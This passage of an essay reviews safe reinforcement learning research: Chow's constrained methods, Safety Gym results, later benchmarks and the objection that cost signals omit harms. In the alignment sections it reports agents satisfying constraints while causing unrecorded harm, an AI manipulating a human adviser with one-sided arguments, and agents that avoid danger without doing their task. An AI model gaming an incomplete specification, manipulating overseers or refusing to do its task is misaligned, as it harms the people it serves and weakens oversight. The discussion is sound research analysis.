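| CPO | 8 | 6 |

The closest comparison for CPO is TRPO-Lagrangian, since both extend TRPO. They met the limit in the same number of navigation tasks, but in the tasks where they failed, CPO's average cost was about 1.95 times the limit, compared with 1.6 times for TRPO-Lagrangian. Steadier training didn't guarantee a safer final policy, since the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in fewer navigation tasks than the plain version.

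Some of CPO's trouble in 2019 may have come from the code. Ji and his co-authors ran both OpenAI's implementation of CPO and their own on four navigation tasks. OpenAI's version incurred 1.5 to 2.1 times as much cost as theirs, but it also earned more reward. Both versions exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks. If two implementations of the same algorithm can differ this much, CPO's scores are a poor guide to how Chow's related but different method would do.

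### A test of a tail-risk limit

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) comes closest to benchmarking Chow's tail-risk limits. It includes WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that limits the CVaR of the cost instead of the average cost. Chow's percentile-risk paper uses the same kind of limit with a different learning algorithm. In the benchmark, the CVaR covered the worst half of outcomes rather than a small tail.

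In a simple purpose-built task, an agent had to get as close as it could to the center of a forbidden circle. WCSAC kept its average cost within the limit of 5 at all four difficulty levels, but at three of them it quickly settled in a safe spot well short of the best one it could have reached. On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, it exceeded the limit every time, with average costs of 93, 42 and 75. CPO met the limit on two of the three and TRPO-Lagrangian on one, which reverses their order in the 2019 benchmark. Three seeds are too few to establish which algorithm is better, but the results do show that a stricter limit doesn't help if the algorithm can't enforce it.

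Eckel and his co-authors also object to total cost as a measure of safety during training, because one long violation can have the same total cost as many brief ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the run. At the hardest level of their own task, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, the new measure averaged 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC over the worst tenth of cases.

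### Where later work places Chow

The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues, which runs no experiments, shows how widely the field has adopted constraints, but it omits Chow's best-known methods. CVaR is not among its seven formulations, and his Lyapunov methods are not in its table of representative algorithms. CVaR may be absent because the survey follows an older classification that puts risk-sensitive methods in a separate category. Chow appears only as a co-author of a 2021 paper on constraints written in ordinary language, an approach the survey calls promising.

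Wachi and his co-authors prove that a limit on expected total cost can be rewritten as a limit at every step by tracking how much of the cost budget remains. This resembles Chow's Lyapunov method. They expect step-by-step limits to be easier to work with in the long run, both in theory and in practice.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, discuss both of Chow's Lyapunov papers at length. They credit him with a framework that suits reinforcement learning and works with many algorithms. They also list its drawbacks: there may be no policy that passes the checks, the results can be too cautious, and correcting the agent's choices can distort what it learns from them. They name the need for a safe starting policy as an open problem. They don't test his methods either. Six years after Safety Gym, they say that a numerical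 comparison across the papers they review is not generally possible, because the tasks, constraints and measures differ too much.

Like Chow's Lyapunov method, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is already safe. During each run, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would still incur, and switches to that policy if the sum reaches the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues proved that this keeps expected cost within the limit throughout training with high probability, under assumptions about the environment and the cautious policy. They place Chow's 2018 paper among methods that handle large problems well but often don't seek out informative experience, and so may never find the best policy. Their algorithm beat the others they tested on a set of tasks that included some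 from Safety Gym, and they also ran it on real hardware.

Other researchers reject limits on average cost for the most dangerous applications. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues cite Chow's Lyapunov and CVaR papers as examples of methods that control a statistic but permit failures in individual runs. They want the probability of failure to be zero. Their safety filter overrides an action only if the action could lead to a state from which the agent might be unable to avoid failure. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

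They tested two approximate filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the car. One simulates what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on either task and earned at least as much reward as the alternatives. CPO had the most violations on one task and the second most on the other, but it only aims to keep cost within a budget, so it allows some violations. Chow's methods were again not in the comparison. The filter needs a simulator and a definition of failure, which was crossing a wall in both tasks and also hitting a pillar in one.

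## The alignment objection: a satisfied constraint may not match human intent

An algorithm does well on a benchmark if it keeps the recorded cost within the threshold, even if the cost signal omits something people care about. But a designer has to write that signal and can get it wrong, just as they can with a reward function.

Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Reward functions that look correct have led agents to behave badly, and constrained reinforcement learning still needs a reward function and usually cost functions as well. If these functions contain errors, the agent may be unsafe while satisfying every constraint, so critics say the approach only moves the alignment problem elsewhere.

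Training makes such errors matter more, because the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest reward. If the cost signal omits a harm and causing that harm earns slightly more reward, training favors policies that cause it. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which designers block one harmful way to earn reward and the agent settles on the closest one they left open. Safety Gym's reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, was curious whether more work on constraints would produce concrete examples of this.

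### Traffic lights and advanced AI

The objection has little force for some systems, because engineers can write down what safety requires. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made this distinction in a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter while commenting on an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Kohli compared unsafe AI to software with bugs. Programmers tolerate many bugs, but for critical systems such as traffic lights they can test heavily and prove that the program meets its specification. Kohli wanted similar tools for machine learning.

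Shah liked the comparison but thought that advanced AI differed because nobody can formally specify what we want from it, whereas he guessed that engineers can formally state a traffic light's safety constraints. Mistakes in either system can be extremely harmful. Kohli also considers working out what to verify a major challenge. Shah saw this as a new kind of problem and expected Kohli to disagree.

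Ray and his co-authors motivate their work with some safety requirements that are easy to measure and others that are hard. An AI system that manages a power grid should not damage critical infrastructure, and engineers know how to measure an overloaded line. A recommender system should not show people psychologically harmful content, but whether a video harms someone depends on who is watching. Most of Chow's test problems are closer to the power grid example, because collision energy and the number of obstacles hit are easy to measure and almost everyone wants both kept low.

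### The vase that costs nothing

A constraint can omit a harm even when that harm is easy to measure. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, a vase stands among the danger zones, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost signal. A robot that stays out of the zones and knocks over the vase on every run therefore has a constraint cost of 0. In the harder version, the robot incurs a cost whenever it touches or moves a vase. Ray and his co-authors documented the easier version's exemption, so they did not overlook the vase.

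A limit on tail risk doesn't help. Let $Z$ be the recorded cost of a run and $H$ the harm that the signal leaves out. If the robot always avoids the danger zones and always breaks the vase, and its owner would put the loss at 50, then for every worst fraction $q$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z+H)=50 .$$

The designer can shrink the worst fraction from 10% to 1%, or lower the threshold to 0, and the robot still satisfies the constraint. Chow's theorem about wrong models doesn't cover this case either. The adversary in that theorem can make bad transitions more likely, but it can't change the cost assigned to each run. If every run has a recorded cost of 0, the highest average cost the adversary can produce is also 0.

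A stricter limit can even increase a harm that the cost signal omits. In the earlier fork example, the detour crosses the owner's lawn, which the cost signal ignores. Without a limit, the robot always takes the shortcut, so it never crosses the lawn. It crosses the lawn in 75% of runs under a limit of 1 on the average cost, and in 97.5% under the same limit on the CVaR of the worst 10%.

Designers could instead try a general rule that doesn't require listing harms. One proposal forbids any step that the agent can't undo, which would protect the vase. Ray and his co-authors reject this as a general definition of safety because it also rules out good actions that can't be undone. Other researchers penalize side effects, or assume that how people arrange their surroundings gives clues to their preferences. An unbroken vase in a busy room would be such a clue, since people have evidently avoided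 knocking it over.

### Learning the "don'ts" from people

Ray and his co-authors reply that designers don't have to write the cost function by hand. Researchers already learn reward functions from human data, for example by asking people which of two behaviors they prefer and training a model to predict the answers. They can learn cost functions with the same techniques. In the Safety Gym announcement, OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as one of the three open problems that most interested its researchers.

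They also conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. A reward function for assembling widgets may be little use for assembling doodads, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They expect that separating the "dos" from the "don'ts" will make safety requirements easier to learn and help agents meet them more reliably, because algorithms generally need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem. Their experiments don't test these conjectures.

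The rule against striking people suits the conjecture because it hardly depends on the task, but many other limits do depend on it. For example, a cleaning robot should keep away from vases, but a robot that packs vases has to pick them up.

In a 2021 paper that Chow co-wrote on constraints in ordinary language, an agent learns to interpret written constraints while learning one task, then must learn a new task with different rewards while still obeying such constraints. Language also makes a limit easier to state. A person can express a ban on entering lava before having been in water in one sentence, but a formula for the ban must track the whole history of a run. Someone still has to think of the rule, so this doesn't solve the problem of harms that nobody thought to mention.

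The newsletter's reviewer accepted that constraints might only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost, but was still somewhat optimistic. People often think in terms of limits and fuzzy goals rather than exact trade-offs, so constraints may capture their intuitions better than a single reward does. This helps more with deciding how much of a known harm to accept than with recognizing that something is a harm.

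### Would the agent find out that its goal is wrong?

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued that research on safe exploration leaves out an important kind of exploration, in which an agent tests whether its goal is the right one. An agent that explores to pursue its current goal has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong. In his example, an agent has learned to look for a green arrow in a maze, although its designers wanted it to reach the end. Exploring a larger maze makes it better at finding arrows, but it won't try both the arrow and the end of the maze to learn which one its designers meant.

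Hubinger saw Safety Gym as valuable research on avoiding traps in the environment, but such research does not address how an agent would discover that its objective is wrong. For example, a robot can become very good at avoiding danger zones without learning that its owner cares about a vase.

Shah replied that Hubinger was combining two nearly unrelated problems. In machine learning, safe exploration means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, as when a self-driving car learns without a single collision. An agent that explores in ways meant to deceive or hurt people is a different problem. Shah claimed only that constraints spare designers from tuning the trade-off between reward and safety.

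Shah's answer to the problem of discovering a wrong objective was to make the agent uncertain about what people want. It would then have a reason to seek information about its objective whenever that information was valuable enough. Hubinger agreed in principle but thought it was unclear how to build such an agent, how to verify success, or which possible objectives the agent should consider.

Hubinger later said he would generally count constraints as part of the objective, just written slightly differently. If so, a mistake in a constraint is a mistake in the objective, just like a mistake in the reward. Alex Ray, one of Safety Gym's creators, predicted in the same discussion that the sharp line between accidents and other unwanted behavior would fade. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but its designers also want it to avoid movements that cause extra wear over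 time.

Shah's reply is a fair defense of constrained reinforcement learning on its own terms, but the objection still stands. The robot that breaks an exempt vase follows its designers' specification without error or deception, yet it doesn't do what the owner wanted.

In his comments on Safety Gym in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah said it was unclear how much the research mattered for long-term safety. He usually worried about an AI system that plots against people because it has different goals, rather than one that doesn't know what people want it to avoid. He also noted that an agent that starts with no knowledge of its constraints has to violate them to learn what they are. Avoiding every violation requires another source of information, such as a human overseer. Chow's feasible baseline is only a partial substitute because it limits violations only on average.

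### Do learned costs capture what people want?

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, built a system that learns costs from verdicts on an agent's behavior. An evaluator looks at a run, or a segment of one, and marks it unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The system must then work out which steps were to blame. If a particular action in a particular state appears $g$ times in segments marked safe and $b$ times in segments marked unsafe, the system estimates its probability of being safe as

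$$p_{\text{safe}}=\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

A step's score is the share of its appearances that are in safe segments, and a step that scores below one half gets a cost of 1. For example, a harmless turn that appears 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones scores 0.375, so the system wrongly treats it as unsafe. A truly unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments and scores 0, so the system errs toward caution. Chirra and his co-authors proved that, with enough feedback about every state, any policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

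However, "true cost" in this theorem means the evaluator's standard. If the evaluator doesn't mind a broken vase, or doesn't notice it, a run that breaks one and does nothing else wrong counts as safe. More feedback from the same evaluator only increases the system's confidence that breaking the vase is safe.

The experiments have the same limitation, because a script produced the verdicts from each environment's own cost function, without any human feedback. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, the system reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with access to the true costs. With the simplest robot on a goal task, its return was 24.7, compared with 26.2 for that best run, and its average cost was 35.1 against a limit of 40. These results are good evidence that an algorithm can recover a cost function from yes-or-no verdicts, but they aren't evidence that the cost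 function matches what people want.

Human feedback would also be harder to collect. In the goal and pushing tasks, the evaluator had to judge every step separately because the robot touched small obstacles only briefly. Chirra and his co-authors acknowledge that such detailed feedback can be expensive and that human judgments are often noisy. They call for experiments with real people.

They also tested whether a learned cost could transfer between robots. They used the cost learned with the simplest robot to train the four-legged Doggo on the same task, with no further feedback. On the goal task, Doggo's reward was 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one. Its average cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. This is encouraging, but Ray and his co-authors conjectured about transfer to a new task, and here only the robot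 changed.

Even a conscientious human evaluator can't mark a harm she doesn't recognize. Shah raised this problem with Vanessa Kosoy, who had designed an algorithm that hands some decisions to a human adviser. In the discussion under the Alignment Newsletter issue with the traffic-light comparison, he imagined an AI that builds a complicated gadget to maximize paperclips and an adviser who doesn't realize the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips.

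Kosoy answered that a cautious adviser would never carry out a plan without understanding it, and that the AI could only do the kinds of things the adviser might do. To avoid limiting the AI too much, she suggested that it write an explanation that the adviser could follow and find convincing. She conceded that this wasn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could give every argument for its plan and none against it. Her approach doesn't need a complete list of harms, but it depends on the adviser's judgment and keeps the AI close to what the adviser would do.

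### Learned constraints for language models

Developers commonly adapt language models to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human judgments. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains the language model to maximize a learned helpfulness score under the constraint that a learned measure of harm stays below a threshold. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports that Safe RLHF reduced harmful outputs more effectively than standard RLHF without making the model much less helpful.

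Safe RLHF follows the suggestion that costs can come from human data. But the threshold applies to the learned cost measure, so an answer that hurts someone in a way the measure doesn't capture adds no cost, just as hitting the vase adds none.

Chua and her co-authors propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad behavior. They would also minimize the CVaR of the learned costs to protect against adversarial prompts and unfamiliar situations. They cite Chow's 2018 Lyapunov paper as a basis for risk-averse learning, although its guarantee covers average cost, not the tail.

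Their experiment tests much less than they propose. An agent moves through a five-by-five grid of rooms, described to it in text, and must reach the opposite corner without entering a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, a second danger zone appears. The system learns from example runs that either avoid the danger zones or enter them, so the location of the zones determines which examples are bad. The agent then maximizes its reward minus 0.5 times the learned cost. This objective has no CVaR term and no threshold, so the cost is a fixed penalty rather than a constraint.

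Chua and her co-authors tested a simple agent and one based on DistilBERT, a small language model. They compared the learned constraint with a hand-written one and with none. These are the averages over ten trials after the second danger zone appeared:

| Agent | Constraint | Runs that reached the goal safely | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Learned | 23% | 1.52 |
| Simple | Hand-written | 21% | 1.86 |
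| Simple | None | 19% | 2.59 |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT | Hand-written | 90% | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT | None | 29% | 2.18 |

Among the simple agents, the differences in success are small compared with the variation from trial to trial, and so is the difference in violations between the learned and hand-written constraints. The learned constraint reduced violations by about 40% compared with no constraint, but that difference is only about as large as the variation between trials. The DistilBERT agent with the learned constraint had no violations, but it seldom reached the goal. Its reported spread implies that it succeeded on every run in two of the ten trials and on none in the other eight. In those eight trials it avoided danger without doing the task, much like the Doggo agents in Safety Gym, which isn't what a user would intend either.

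The training labels may have contributed to this. The method labels every step of a bad example as a violation, including the harmless steps before the agent enters a danger zone. For the simple agent, the learned constraint assigned slightly raised danger to some harmless moves. Chirra's system is similarly biased towards caution on long segments.

Chua and her co-authors acknowledge that biased or incomplete examples could have unintended consequences, and that learned constraints may not capture every aspect of safety. Neither her team nor Chirra's asked people whether the trained agents behaved as they wanted, or looked for harms that the labels didn't cover.
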